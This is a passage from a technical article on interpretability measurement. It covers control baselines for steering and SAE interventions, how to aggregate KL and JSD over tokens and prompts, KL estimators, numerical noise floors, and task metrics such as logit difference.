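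The experiment covered steps of length up to 101 and about 2 million tokens. At equal length, steps towards another activation, real or random, produced a higher KL than mixtures did, so some of their effect probably came from removing part of the original activation x. Mixtures had a larger effect than isotropic vectors. Real and covariance-matched mixtures hardly differed, which casts doubt on Heimersheim and Mendel's earlier finding that GPT-2 reacts sooner to a push towards a real activation than to one towards a random activation. They took this as a sign that the model is more sensitive to true feature directions, but both of their pushes removed part of x, and most of the contrast disappeared without that removal.

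The difference y − x is still a suitable control for activation patching. Patching replaces x, so the natural comparison is with patches from unrelated prompts. A steering vector leaves x in place, so the mixture is a fairer control for it.

### The dispute over SAE errors

How researchers interpreted the errors of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) depended on the baseline they chose. In March 2024, Wes Gurnee replaced residual-stream activations in GPT-2 small with SAE reconstructions, one layer at a time. He compared each reconstruction with a random point at the same distance from the original activation. Over 2 million tokens, the average forward KL was 2.2 to 4.5 times as large for the reconstructions as for the random points, depending on the layer, and the rise in loss was two to four times as large. For SAEs trained on attention outputs, the KL ratio was only 0.9 to 1.7.

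Gurnee called the errors pathological because they did far more harm than expected for their length. SAEs are trained to reduce the distance between activation and reconstruction, on the assumption that shorter errors do less harm. He concluded that the errors were systematic, and that reducing them further might not make SAEs more faithful to the model.

He also tested some simpler explanations. The whole distribution of KL values had shifted, so a few extreme tokens could not alone explain the higher average. When he intervened on a single token, the reconstruction's KL there was still more than twice the random one, so the gap could not be fully accounted for by SAE errors at neighbouring tokens reinforcing one another in a way that independent random errors could not. The results were more mixed when he compared single reconstructions with 500 random points each. Many reconstructions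 were about as harmful as the random points, and many others were far worse.

These comparisons all used isotropic points, and Gurnee noted that real activations are not isotropic. Lee and Heimersheim repeated the analysis with mixtures as the baseline. They confirmed that reconstructions give a much higher KL than isotropic points, but mixtures generally came much closer to the reconstructions. At layer 6, reconstructions from SAEs of varying sparsity had nearly the same KL as the covariance-matched mixture. The match varied considerably between layers, and they could not explain why.

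Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) later wrote in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* that the effect disappears with the new baseline. Lee and Heimersheim's results support this at layer 6, but elsewhere they support only the weaker claim that the gap is mostly much smaller.

The comparison with the new baseline also measures something different. Gurnee's comparison shows that an SAE error is more harmful than an arbitrary error of the same length, and nobody has overturned that result. Lee and Heimersheim's comparison shows that an SAE error is about as harmful as adding the difference between two unrelated activations. This is little reassurance to someone who wants to use the SAE, because such a difference consists of things the model represents. If the SAE's errors were mostly meaningless noise, they should do much less harm than adding that difference.

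Engels and colleagues found separate evidence that the errors are systematic. They tried to predict each error from the original activation with a linear map, using SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. The map explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error vector, depending on the SAE. A linear probe explained 70% to 95% of the variance in the error's squared length in most layers, though less in the first and last few. When they added the predictable and unpredictable parts of the error separately, each raised the loss roughly in proportion to its size. So Gurnee seems to have been right that the errors follow a pattern, even if they are not unusually harmful for changes that resemble real activations.

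The choice of baseline affects a more favourable claim about SAEs in the same way. Pushing an activation along an SAE feature's direction changes the output more than an isotropic push does, which researchers had taken as evidence that SAEs find directions the model uses. Lee and Heimersheim found this larger effect in all the SAEs they tested. But when they used the covariance-matched mixture as the baseline, some SAEs' features had a larger effect than the baseline and others a smaller one, depending on the type of SAE and how many features it activates per token.

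They also tested end-to-end SAEs, which are trained to keep the output KL low. The error directions of these SAEs had little effect up to a length of about 50, and then the effect grew rapidly. An SAE trained to keep KL low will naturally do well when KL is the measure, so beating a control of equal length is weaker evidence in its favor than it would be for an ordinary SAE.

### Another feature from the same SAE

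When a researcher suppresses an SAE feature because it seems to represent a particular concept, even a mixture control doesn't show whether suppressing any other feature of that SAE would have worked as well. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification* for features meant to stop models from revealing personal data.

They fine-tuned three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters on synthetic clinical notes, each ending with a patient's name, ID, phone number and email address. They trained SAEs at three layers of each model and, for each type of data, selected the feature whose suppression most reduced the log-probability of the correct data. The intervention subtracted twice the feature's contribution wherever the feature was active. The first control subtracted a vector of the same length in a random direction at the same tokens, averaged over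 three draws. The second subtracted vectors of that length in the directions of 20 other features from the same SAE.

Of the 36 combinations of model, layer and data type, 17 lowered the log-probability by at least 0.3, which by itself would look like success. The study also required the correct tokens to fall in the model's ranking, and both effects to be at least five times those of the isotropic control. Only one combination passed, and relaxing the factor to two let in only two more. The second control covered four cases, all involving names:

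| Model and layer | Selected feature | Isotropic control | Average of 20 other features | Features with a stronger effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 16 | −1.06 | −0.001 | −0.007 | 0 of 20 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 8 | −4.57 | −1.97 | −6.60 | 14 of 20 |
| Qwen3-8B, layer 18 | −1.38 | −0.88 | −1.04 | 2 of 20 |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | −2.80 | −7.52 | −9.10 | 20 of 20 |

The values are changes in log-probability. At layer 8 of Llama, the selected feature has 2.3 times the effect of the isotropic control, but most other features have larger effects. With only the isotropic control, a researcher might have concluded that the feature was specific to names.

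The ratio to a control also depends on the strength of the intervention. In the Qwen case, the selected feature had a larger effect than the isotropic control when Lee and colleagues subtracted its contribution once or twice, but a smaller effect when they subtracted it three times or more. Ratios can also mislead when the control does almost nothing. The ratio of 1,995 that they report for layer 16 of Llama mostly reflects a control effect close to the limit of measurement. Elsewhere, a feature with a ratio of 115 changed the log-probability by only 0.014. Reporting both effects as well as their ratio avoids this confusion.

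A partly random SAE is another baseline for a trained one. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) froze either the encoder or the decoder at random values and trained the rest. Substituting the reconstructions from these SAEs into a language model gave only modestly worse KL and loss than substituting those from fully trained SAEs. A third version, whose decoder directions could move slightly from their random starting points, came close to ordinary SAEs and sometimes beat them. A low KL after substitution is therefore poor evidence that the SAE found the model's real features.

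### Matching the effect on the output

A control vector of the same length as the intervention can do much more or much less general damage, which makes specific effects hard to isolate. If a steering vector makes a model more honest and a random vector of the same length doesn't, the random vector may have been too weak to do anything. To rule this out, an output-matched control uses a random vector whose length is adjusted until both vectors change the output by the same amount.

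*SteerCheck* (2026) measures how much each direction changes the model's output on neutral prompts unrelated to the behaviour under study. It averages the forward KL over 16 tokens and rescales each direction until the average lies between 0.09 and 0.11. This fixes vᵀGv on those prompts, where G is the Fisher matrix, but a direction may still favour the behaviour or not. Scaling the directions to equal length instead would let vᵀGv vary too. The match holds only for those prompts, that number of tokens and that model.

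KL grows with the square of a small change, so two measurements are often enough to find the length at which a random vector gives the target KL. If a length of 10 gives a KL of 0.025 and the target is 0.10, the length should rise by a factor of √(0.10/0.025) = 2. The researcher then measures KL at length 20 and corrects again, since the square relationship fails on activation plateaus and for large steps. The search must not use the behaviour, or the control would no longer be independent of the result.

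*SteerCheck* also tests −v, the opposite of the steering vector v. The two vectors have the same length and, for small changes, the same KL, but they should push the behaviour in opposite directions. For example, if both make a model refuse more often, general disruption is a better explanation than a refusal direction.

*How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) compares contrastive activation addition (CAA), which steers with the difference between average activations on positive and negative examples, with three controls. The first is a vector of the same length as the CAA vector, the second is computed the same way as CAA but with shuffled example labels, and the third is matched to CAA's KL divergence on unrelated prompts. The KL matching succeeded in 94.7% of attempts. Across 109 combinations of settings, CAA moved behaviour in the intended direction by 0.124 on average, while all three controls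 averaged close to zero. In these tests, the effect therefore depended on the vector's direction and could not be explained by its length or by general disruption to the model.

The study used 20 random directions per control and sensibly treats its comparison with their 97.5th percentile as descriptive. A steering vector no different from the random ones would still beat all 20 of them one time in 21. Reducing that probability to 2.5% or less requires at least 39 random directions.

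An output-matched control is chosen to have the same KL as the intervention, so it can't show whether that KL is large. It tests whether two changes that disturb the output equally differ in some other respect, such as their effect on a particular answer. To judge the KL itself, a researcher can compare it with the KL from a random vector of the same length as the intervention's, or report how long a random vector must be to reach the same KL.

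### Do random directions do too little damage or too much?

*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* asked eight models whether someone had altered their computation. A model might notice a general disturbance without recognising what the researcher had changed, so the study used output matching to create a random disturbance of equal effect. According to the paper, an isotropic vector of equal length does too little damage because it is nearly perpendicular to the directions in which the model represents features. Lee and colleagues start from the same geometry but worry that an isotropic vector might disrupt predictions more than a feature direction would, because it takes the activation away from the region where real activations lie. If so, their finding that random vectors outperformed selected features could be an artefact of the control.

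These two expectations conflict, and most of the evidence supports the first. Lee and Heimersheim's isotropic vectors had less effect than both mixtures and SAE features of equal length. In all four of Lee and colleagues' cases, other SAE features also had a larger average effect than the isotropic control. The four cases are not conclusive, because the differences were small for Qwen and Gemma. In those two cases, the effect also varied greatly between features or the isotropic average came from only three draws. But the results do rule out the artefact that Lee and colleagues feared for Gemma, since other features from the same SAE also outperformed the selected one.

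An isotropic control can have a larger effect than the intervention. In Gemma, it lowered the log-probability 2.7 times as much as the selected feature did. The control reflects the average sensitivity over all directions, and a badly chosen feature can fall below that average. Strength may also matter. A small random perturbation may stay on an activation plateau where one along a feature direction does not, while a large random perturbation leaves the plateau and can do serious damage. This would fit the reversal at higher strengths in Qwen.

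The two studies also measured different things. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* matched the average JSD between output distributions, which can't exceed 0.693, whereas Lee and colleagues measured the log-probability of particular tokens, which can fall without limit. A vector that badly damages the model's predictions in general will also make a patient's name very unlikely. The interventions in the Gemma and Qwen cases lowered accuracy on tests of medical and general knowledge by 12 to 34 percentage points, while the one in layer 16 of Llama lowered it by at most one. A control with the same KL on unrelated text would show how much of the suppression came from this general damage.

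Matching a control's effect on outputs to the intervention's can be difficult. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* came close for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with a JSD of 0.231 against a target of 0.234. For Mistral-7B-Instruct, the control was about 40% too strong, at 0.080 against 0.057, and the other six models had only a control of fixed length. The mismatch did little harm here, because a strict control matters most when a result has already survived an easier one, and the models' answers didn't distinguish the intervention even from a run in which nothing had changed.

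### Scores scaled to a worst case

Many SAE papers replace the control with a catastrophe. Gupte, Zhang and Khalili (2026), in *When Pruning Meets Interpretability*, study whether SAEs still work after someone deletes part of a model's weights to make it cheaper to run. One of their measures is a normalised KL score:

score = 1 − KL(original || SAE) / KL(original || zero ablation)

A score of 1 means that the reconstruction leaves the output unchanged, and 0 means that it does as much damage as replacing the activation with zeros. The result depends heavily on how much damage the zeros do. Suppose two SAEs both cause a KL of 0.2:

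| Site | KL with the SAE | KL with zeros | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One feed-forward sublayer | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| The whole residual stream | 0.2 | 10 | 0.98 |

As with the share of loss recovered, the second SAE looks excellent only because zeroing the whole residual stream does so much damage. If the denominator used a random vector of equal length instead, the ratios of 2.2 to 4.5 in Gurnee's experiment would give scores between −1.2 and −3.5. Scores near 1 can also hide local failures. Gupte and colleagues note that a score of 0.99 is compatible with 5% of an SAE's features behaving incorrectly, provided the others compensate.

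Some researchers object that normalised scores, and even the raw rise in loss, give the wrong sense of scale. Reducing a language model's loss becomes more expensive as the loss falls, so a rise from 1.5 to 2.0 undoes far more training than a rise from 4.5 to 5.0. They propose converting the loss with the SAE into the amount of computation it would take to train a model that bad. By their estimate, inserting a typical SAE at one layer left a model about as good as one trained with a tenth to a hundredth of the computation, or less. (This was a judgement about the SAEs of 2024.)

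To see how this can happen, suppose that the part of the loss that training can remove is proportional to C^(−0.15), where C is the amount of computation, and that it is 0.5 in the clean model. Zero ablation raises the loss by 10:

| Rise in loss with the SAE | Normalised score | Equivalent training computation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 30% |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 1% |

Others in the same discussion agreed that zero ablation makes SAEs look better than they are, but doubted the conversion was practical because it is hard to find the right curve for a given model. They preferred to report the rise in loss directly, or to test whether SAEs help with real tasks despite the damage. The objection also applies to KL, because a large model may have many components that each improve its predictions slightly. An intervention could then destroy more of the large model's internal structure than of a small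 model's and still produce the same KL.

A large term shared by two results can also make a useful feature look no better than a random direction. In a follow-up experiment, Lee and colleagues measured the log-probability of a piece of personal data after its own text minus its log-probability after an altered text. They did this with a feature removed and with a random direction removed, and counted the feature as indistinguishable from random if the ratio of the two results was between 0.5 and 2. By this test, 97.3% of the features were indistinguishable from random. But for email addresses in Llama, the difference in log-probability was 3.560 with nothing removed and 3.559 with a random direction removed. Removing a feature would have had to lower the difference by about 1.78 to count as different from random, even though removing the random direction lowered it by only 0.001. Subtracting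 each result from 3.560 before comparing them would have isolated the effect of each removal.

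## Combining values over tokens, prompts and generated text

Each next-token KL or JSD value is computed at one position in one text, but a paper usually reports one number for thousands of positions. Two researchers who test the same intervention can get very different numbers if they choose different texts or average in different ways.

### Fixed text or the model's own text

Under teacher forcing, both runs are conditioned on the same 49 tokens when they predict the 50th, so any difference between the predictions comes from the intervention. *The Lattice of Transition Laws* (2026) applies the same idea to models that can fill in several characters at each step. Its evaluation scores the true characters at the selected positions and reveals them to the model before the next step, so sampling errors cannot affect later predictions.

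Teacher forcing can also hide an effect. Suppose an intervention makes a model comply with a request it would normally refuse, and the fixed text is a refusal. The predictions with and without the intervention differ strongly at the first word. But after "I'm sorry, but I", both runs predict "can't", and KL stays near zero for the rest of the text. The average over 100 tokens is low even though the intervened model would have complied if it had generated its own text.

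That difference appears when each model generates its own text, but the two runs then no longer share positions to compare. One solution is to score one model's text with the other model. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), the steered model generates a response, and the unsteered model's cross-entropy on it (average surprise per token) measures how natural the response looks. The baseline is the unsteered model's cross-entropy on its own response.

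The gap between those two scores is not a KL divergence, because the cross-entropy of steered text equals the reverse KL per token plus the steered model's own entropy. If both texts score 1.0 nats per token, but steering has made the model so repetitive that its entropy is only 0.2, the gap is zero and the reverse KL is 0.8. *The Lattice of Transition Laws* checks for a similar problem. It scores generated text with a separate model, but because degenerate text can have a low loss, it also compares symbol frequencies with those of the corpus.

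Forced and free text sometimes give nearly the same result. *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026) steered the emotion of a model that listens and speaks at the same time. Anger reached 25% of its ceiling when the researchers fixed the words and 26% when the model chose them, and surprise reached 30% and 31% respectively. Fixing the words probably mattered little because the emotion was mainly in the voice. There is no reason to expect such close agreement when an intervention changes what a text model writes.

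### The chain rule for KL

Let P and Q be the probabilities that the clean and intervened models give to whole texts. The probability of a text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each given the tokens before it (the prefix). The log ratio ln(P/Q) is therefore a sum with one term per token, and KL(P || Q) is the average of this sum over texts from P. The term at position t depends only on the prefix and on token t. Averaging it over token t gives the ordinary next-token KL, and an average over prefixes remains:

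KL(P || Q) = Σ_t E_(prefix from P) [ KL(p_t || q_t) ]

KL divergence averages over its first distribution, so the prefixes must be sampled from that distribution. The clean model must generate the text for forward KL, and the intervened model must generate it for reverse KL.

Suppose the clean model starts its answer with "Sorry" with probability 0.9 and with "Sure" with probability 0.1, and an intervention swaps the two probabilities. After "Sorry", both runs continue identically. After "Sure", the clean model continues with "but" with probability 0.9 and "here" with probability 0.1, and the intervention swaps these too. Each swap has a KL of 1.758 in either direction, so only the prefixes can make the totals differ:

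| Prefixes from | First token | Second token | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean run | 1.758 | 0.1 × 1.758 | 1.934 |
| Intervened run | 1.758 | 0.9 × 1.758 | 3.340 |

The first total is the forward KL of the whole texts, and the second is the reverse KL. Computing reverse KLs token by token on text from the clean run would give 1.934, which is 42% too low.

The average KL on a corpus such as Wikipedia measures how much the intervention changes predictions on that corpus, which is often what a researcher wants to know. It is not the KL between the two models' distributions over texts, because neither model generated the corpus. The sum of KL over tokens grows with the length of the text, so a paper that reports it should also give the number of tokens or the value per token. When a model generates the text, the sum should include the end-of-text token, since an intervention may change when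 the model stops.

JSD has no equivalent rule. One hundred tokens with a JSD of 0.01 each add up to 1.0, but the JSD between two distributions over whole texts cannot exceed 0.693. In terms of the coin flip, an observer learns less from each token once earlier tokens have given evidence about which run produced the text, but each per-token JSD treats the two runs as equally likely again. An average of per-token JSDs is still a valid summary. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) uses per-token JSD to compare models before and after reinforcement learning. It measures JSD on text that the trained model generated, so its values describe how much the models' predictions differ in contexts that the trained model reaches.

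### Steering with prefixes from the clean model

Entesari and colleagues want to increase a reward while limiting the reverse KL of whole responses, which has to be measured on prefixes that the steered model generates. The gradient of this KL is hard to estimate because changing the steering vector at one token affects both the prediction there and the text the model goes on to write, which changes the KL at every later position.

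The method approximates each next-token KL as half the variance of the logit changes. It also approximates the average over the steered model's prefixes by using prefixes from the original model. The search starts without steering, so these prefixes come from its first batch of responses, which the method reuses throughout. The resulting gradient also omits the effect of steering on later prefixes.

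Entesari and colleagues prove that halving every steering vector cuts their bound on the gradient's error to a quarter, but only halves the gradient. The approximation is therefore good for weak steering, but the bound guarantees little when steering is strong. The part of the bound that covers the change of prefixes adds up the steering at all earlier positions and multiplies the sum by the square root of the vocabulary size (about 224 for GPT-2).

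The method found the highest average reward in six of seven combinations of model and task. For LFM2.5-1.2B, a model with 1.2 billion parameters, the paper also reports KL on 100 prompts:

| Method | Best reward found | Summed KL on the original model's prefixes |
|---|---|---|
| Steering with the approximate KL penalty | 9.60 | 47.5 |
| Steering without a penalty | 9.31 | 162.2 |
| AISP, an earlier steering method | 9.28 | 303.9 |
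| Best of 256 unsteered responses | 8.89 | not applicable |
| Steering with a direct KL penalty | 8.49 | 120.1 |
| Steering with a penalty on vector length | 8.39 | 0.92 |

The KL column combines reverse KLs with prefixes from the clean model, the same mismatch as in the 1.934 from the "Sorry" example. Entesari and colleagues acknowledge that its values aren't KLs of whole responses. Their search already generates text from the steered model, so they could repeat the measurement on that text to see how much the choice of prefixes affects the values.

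The reward column is for the best response from the whole search, but the KL column is for the final steering vectors, which may not have produced that response. A low KL alone doesn't mean the search worked well. With a penalty on vector length, the search kept KL below 1 but found worse responses than picking the best of 256 unsteered ones.

In a separate test on 500 prompts, the average reward was 9.26 with prefixes from the original model, 9.06 with prefixes from the steered model, and 8.92 when the method also recalculated the token probabilities under the current steering. The version with original-model prefixes needs the least compute, and it did at least as well as the more exact versions in this single run. This result supports using that version to search for good responses, but the test did not measure how closely it approximates KL.

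### When the mean misleads

Suppose an intervention gives 99 tokens a KL of 0.001 and one token a KL of 5. The mean is 0.051, the same as for an intervention that gives every token a KL of 0.051. The mean therefore can't distinguish a large change to one prediction from a small change to all of them. The median can (0.001 and 0.051), but reporting only the median would make the first intervention look harmless, although one token contributes 98% of the total KL.

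The mean is the right summary for questions about totals, such as how much information a whole text carries about which run produced it. It is also well suited to comparison with the change in loss, which is a mean too. The median describes a typical token, and changes to fewer than half of the tokens have little effect on it.

Upper percentiles show whether an intervention has large effects at a small share of tokens, as a refusal direction might, but they need plenty of data. With the 100 tokens above, the 99th percentile is 0.001, 0.051 or 5, depending on how the software handles a percentile that falls between two values. The choice matters less with a few thousand tokens. The share of tokens with KL above a fixed threshold, such as 0.1, doesn't depend on this choice and is easier to explain.

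The maximum helps a researcher find passages worth reading, but it rises with the amount of text. If one token in 1,000 has a KL above 5, a sample of 100 tokens has about a 10% chance of including one, and a sample of 10,000 almost certainly includes one. Maxima from samples of different sizes are therefore not comparable.

A curve of KL by position shows whether an effect fades or builds up after the intervention. It is better to count positions from the intervention or from the start of the answer, because counting from the start of prompts with different lengths blurs the curve. Only the longest texts reach the last positions, so a rise there may only mean that long texts differ from short ones. Plotting only texts that reach the last position would rule this out.

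### Confidence intervals over prompts

Tokens from one text are not independent observations. If an intervention strongly affects a prompt about medicine, it probably affects many tokens of that prompt. With n tokens per prompt and a correlation of ρ between the KLs of two tokens from the same prompt, the variance of the mean is larger than for independent tokens by a factor of

1 + (n − 1)ρ

With 100 prompts of 200 tokens each and a ρ of only 0.05, the factor is 10.95. The 20,000 tokens then give about as much information as 1,800 independent ones, and an interval that treats them as independent is 3.3 times too narrow.

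The remedy is to average within each prompt first and treat the prompt averages as the data. Bootstrapping, which draws prompts at random with replacement and recalculates the result many times, then gives an interval without assuming a bell curve:

```
means = np.array([kl.mean() for kl in kl_by_prompt])
draws = rng.choice(means, (10_000, len(means))).mean(axis=1)
low, high = np.percentile(draws, [2.5, 97.5])
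```

For a median or percentile over tokens, each draw should keep all the tokens of the chosen prompts and recalculate the statistic from them. If the prompts come from a few templates, the researcher should draw templates instead, because prompts from the same template also resemble each other.

Readers also need to know whether a "±" describes variation across prompts or uncertainty in the mean. Entesari and colleagues report a KL of 47.5 ± 12.9 for their method, where 12.9 describes the variation across 100 prompts. If 12.9 is a standard deviation, the standard error of the mean is 1.29 and the 95% interval runs from about 45 to 50, well below the 162.2 for steering without a penalty. The rewards of the same two methods, 9.60 ± 3.38 and 9.31 ± 3.30, are much harder to separate. If the samples are treated as independent, the difference of 0.29 has a standard error of 0.47. Both methods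 used the same prompts, so a confidence interval for the mean within-prompt difference would be a better test.

Intervals of this kind don't account for events that never occurred in the sample. If none of 300 prompts shows a large change, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%, because the upper 95% limit for an event that never occurs is roughly 3 divided by the number of prompts.

### When only the most likely tokens are available

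Some services return log-probabilities for only the most likely tokens, and researchers sometimes save only those to limit storage. The safest calculation keeps every token whose probability is known in both runs and combines all others into one "rest" outcome with the remaining probability. Combining outcomes never increases KL or JSD, so the result is a lower bound on the true value.

Rescaling the known probabilities to sum to 1 gives no such guarantee. If an intervention halves the probability of every listed token, from a total of 0.98 to 0.49, the rescaled distributions are identical and KL is zero. Adding a "rest" outcome for the unlisted tokens gives a KL of 0.61. Rescaling can also exaggerate a change. Suppose the only two listed tokens go from 0.05 each to 0.09 and 0.01, while the probabilities of the unlisted tokens, which total 0.90, don't change. The true KL is 0.051, but rescaling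 gives 0.51.

Yan and colleagues provide some evidence that a short list of tokens can be enough. In their samples, 20 tokens accounted for over 90% of JSD, out of vocabularies of 33,000 to 152,000. Most of the 20 were the first pieces of film titles and similar items. But they inspected only samples with a high divergence, where the request narrowed the answer to a few plausible titles. They also had the full distributions, so they could pick the tokens that contributed most to JSD. A service would return the most probable tokens, which may be different.

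Truncation fails when an effect is spread over many tokens. In the earlier example, where the top token keeps its probability of 0.5 and 1,000 other tokens are replaced by a different 1,000, JSD is 0.347. Keeping the 20 most likely tokens of each run, with their probabilities in both, gives 0.007. If the researcher has only each run's own list, the lists share only the top token, and a calculation over shared tokens gives zero. A list of 20 can also miss a harmful token whose probability rises from one in a million to one in a thousand. Reporting the listed tokens' total probability in each run exposes the first problem but not the second.

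### Estimating KL from samples

Even with the full vocabulary, nobody can add up KL over every possible text. Researchers estimate it from samples instead. Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, compares three estimators that need only the probability of each sample under both models. With samples from p and r = q/p, they are

k1 = −ln r

k2 = ½ (ln r)²

k3 = (r − 1) − ln r

The average of k1 is KL(p || q) by definition, but single values are often negative. The average of r under p is exactly 1, because Σ p (q/p) = Σ q. Adding r − 1 therefore leaves the expected value unchanged, and since ln r never exceeds r − 1, k3 is never negative. k2 is never negative either, but it is biased. Schulman tested all three on pairs of normal distributions. The table gives bias and standard deviation per sample as multiples of the true KL:

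| Estimator | Bias, KL 0.005 | Std. dev., KL 0.005 | Bias, KL 0.5 | Std. dev., KL 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 2 |
| k2 | 0.002 | 1.42 | 0.25 | 1.73 |
| k3 | 0 | 1.42 | 0 | 1.7 |

When the true KL is 0.005, k1 needs about 40,000 samples to reduce its standard error to 10% of that value, while k3 needs about 200. Schulman concluded that k3 looked strictly better than k2.

k3 can give poor estimates for language models, because r can be very large for a text that is rare under p and common under q. In the Colosseum example, an intervention raises the probability of "Paris" from one in a million to 0.10, and forward KL is 0.105. Almost every sample from the clean run is another token, for which r is 0.9. For those samples, k1 gives the correct 0.105, but k3 gives 0.005. k3 is still unbiased, but only because about one sample in a million is "Paris" and contributes a value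 near 100,000. A researcher with 1,000 samples will almost certainly report a KL about 20 times too low, and the small spread of the samples will make that estimate look reliable.

Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, found the same weakness in practice. They fine-tuned a GPT-2 model to write positive film reviews and estimated its KL from the version before fine-tuning, using 4,000 generated texts for each of 512 prompts. They also tested an estimator that applies the chain rule directly. It samples a text from the first model, computes the exact next-token KL over the whole vocabulary at each position, and adds up the results. Statisticians call this step Rao-Blackwellisation. The table gives the average estimate and its standard deviation:

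| Estimator | 1 text per prompt | 10 texts per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| k1 | 6.76 ± 0.16 | 6.76 ± 0.05 |
| k3 | 6.28 ± 2.54 | 6.28 ± 0.79 |
| Exact KL at each position | 6.76 ± 0.11 | 6.76 ± 0.03 |

Amini and colleagues attribute the low average of k3 to numerical instability. Texts too rare to appear among the 4,000 samples would also lower it.

The exact-KL estimator is provably unbiased, never negative and never more variable than k1. Here its variance was about half that of k1, so it needed about half as many texts. It also adds little computation, because both models already compute all the logits when they score a text. A researcher with access to the logits can run the usual KL code on text written by the first-named model, and needs k1 or k3 only when the full distributions are unavailable.

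All of these estimators require text sampled from the first model. According to PyTorch's documentation page *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*, k3 on tokens from any other source is still a non-negative divergence but doesn't estimate KL in either direction. This rules out corpus text, as well as text generated with greedy decoding (always taking the most likely token) or with a top-k filter, unless the researcher computes p with the same filter.

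### The numerical noise floor

Two clean runs on the same input can differ slightly, because the result of floating-point addition depends on the order of the terms. In bfloat16, 256 + 1 rounds back to 256, so adding 1 to 256 twice gives 256, while adding the two 1s first gives 258. Hardware usually keeps running sums in higher precision, which makes these errors smaller but does not remove them. The order, and therefore the logits, can change with batch size, padding length or processor type.

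The KL between two clean runs measures this noise floor. Apart from the intervention itself, these runs should differ in every way that the clean and intervened runs will, such as in batch size or in whether the code that modifies activations is running (set to change nothing). Repeating one run under identical conditions may give a KL of exactly zero and miss the noise. The researcher should then summarise the floor in the same way as the result, comparing a maximum with the maximum between clean runs and a sum over a text with the sum between clean runs. Rounding in bfloat16 can cause a KL of about 0.001 at one token, which adds up to 0.5 over 500 such tokens.

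For small effects, subtracting the mean floor from the mean KL is reasonable, because KL is then half the variance of the logit changes, and the variances of an effect and of unrelated noise add up. The subtraction does not work for medians, percentiles or maxima.

Yan and colleagues, who ran their models in bfloat16, handled tiny divergences differently. Their layer score divides by the JSD between the hinted and neutral conversations plus 0.005. If that JSD is itself 0.005, a layer with no effect scores 0.5. They therefore excluded the 40% of samples with the lowest JSD in each condition before ranking the layers. This filter helps, but it removes the same share of samples whether a condition has a strong effect or none. When the hints suggested that the user was white, no model's recommendations shifted significantly, but the ranking still used 60% of the samples. A cut-off based on the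 divergence between two clean runs would remove only samples whose JSD could be explained by noise.

Noise matters more when the models write their own text. If two tokens are nearly tied, a tiny difference can change which one greedy decoding picks, and the texts can differ from that point on. If this has a 0.1% chance of happening at each token, 39% of 500-token answers would differ between two runs without the intervention. A researcher who reports that an intervention changed 45% of the answers should also report that 39% for comparison.

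## Choosing a measure for each kind of intervention

Suppose a researcher edits a model to make it continue "The Colosseum is in" with "Paris". KL and JSD can't measure whether the edit worked. If "Paris" and "Berlin" were equally unlikely before the edit, raising either to the same probability gives the same divergence.

A high divergence can also come from something trivial. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) looked for differences in behaviour between two models at the positions where KL was highest relative to the models' entropies. The method did find differences in what the models wrote, but most were low-level, such as the formatting of a heading or a formula. A researcher who reads only the highest-KL tokens of a steered run could easily find mostly low-level differences too.

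Researchers therefore also need a task measure, which requires them to decide in advance what the intended change is.

### Measures that follow one answer

The usual task measures start from a correct answer and, in most cases, a chosen wrong one:

- **Answer probability** is the probability of "Rome". Some researchers use its logarithm, the log-probability.
- **Logit difference** is the logit of "Rome" minus the logit of "Paris".
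- **Accuracy** is the share of prompts on which the correct answer ranks first, either in the whole vocabulary or among listed candidates.

A logit difference of x means the correct token is e^x times as likely as the wrong one. In *Distilled Circuits* (2025), ablating one set of components in GPT-2 lowered the mean logit difference on a number-sequence task from 6.12 to −0.28. On a prompt with exactly those values, the correct number would go from 455 times as likely as the wrong one to about three quarters as likely.

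The two answers can also be groups of words. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) subtracts the average logit of a set of inanimate words from that of a set of animate words. It uses logits because the difference in average probability, which it also tested, compressed the values numerically. For answers of several tokens, *Beyond Patching* (2026) scores only the first token, which can work only if the two answers begin with different tokens.

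The measures can give very different impressions of the same change. Suppose only two answers are possible and a component adds 2 to the logit of the correct one:

| Logit difference | Probability of the correct answer | Rise in log-probability | Top answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| −6 → −4 | 0.002 → 0.018 | 1.98 | stays wrong |
| −1 → 1 | 0.27 → 0.73 | 1.00 | becomes right |
| 4 → 6 | 0.982 → 0.998 | 0.016 | stays right |

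Only the logit difference gives the component the same credit in every row. Heimersheim and Nanda argue that this makes it the natural unit for a transformer. If u_R and u_P are the unembedding vectors of "Rome" and "Paris", and h is the final residual stream after normalisation, then

logit difference = (u_R − u_P) · h

The residual stream is the sum of the components' outputs, so the logit difference is also a sum of their contributions, apart from the effect of normalisation. A component can easily add 1 to the logit difference, but it cannot easily add 20 percentage points to a probability, because the change in probability also depends on the outputs of every other component.

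The logit difference also leaves out changes that affect both answers equally. If an attention head raises the logits of all city names by the same amount, the probability of "Rome" increases, but the logit difference between "Rome" and "Paris" stays the same because the head doesn't help the model choose between them.

Accuracy changes only when an intervention makes a right answer wrong or a wrong answer right. Suppose ten components each add 1 to the logit difference between the right and wrong answers, and others subtract 4.5, leaving 5.5. Removing any one of the ten lowers the difference to 4.5, so the model still answers correctly and all ten look unimportant. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise against using accuracy to explore a model, but consider it suitable for checking a finished hypothesis, where the question is often whether the model still gets the answer right.

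### One experiment, two measures

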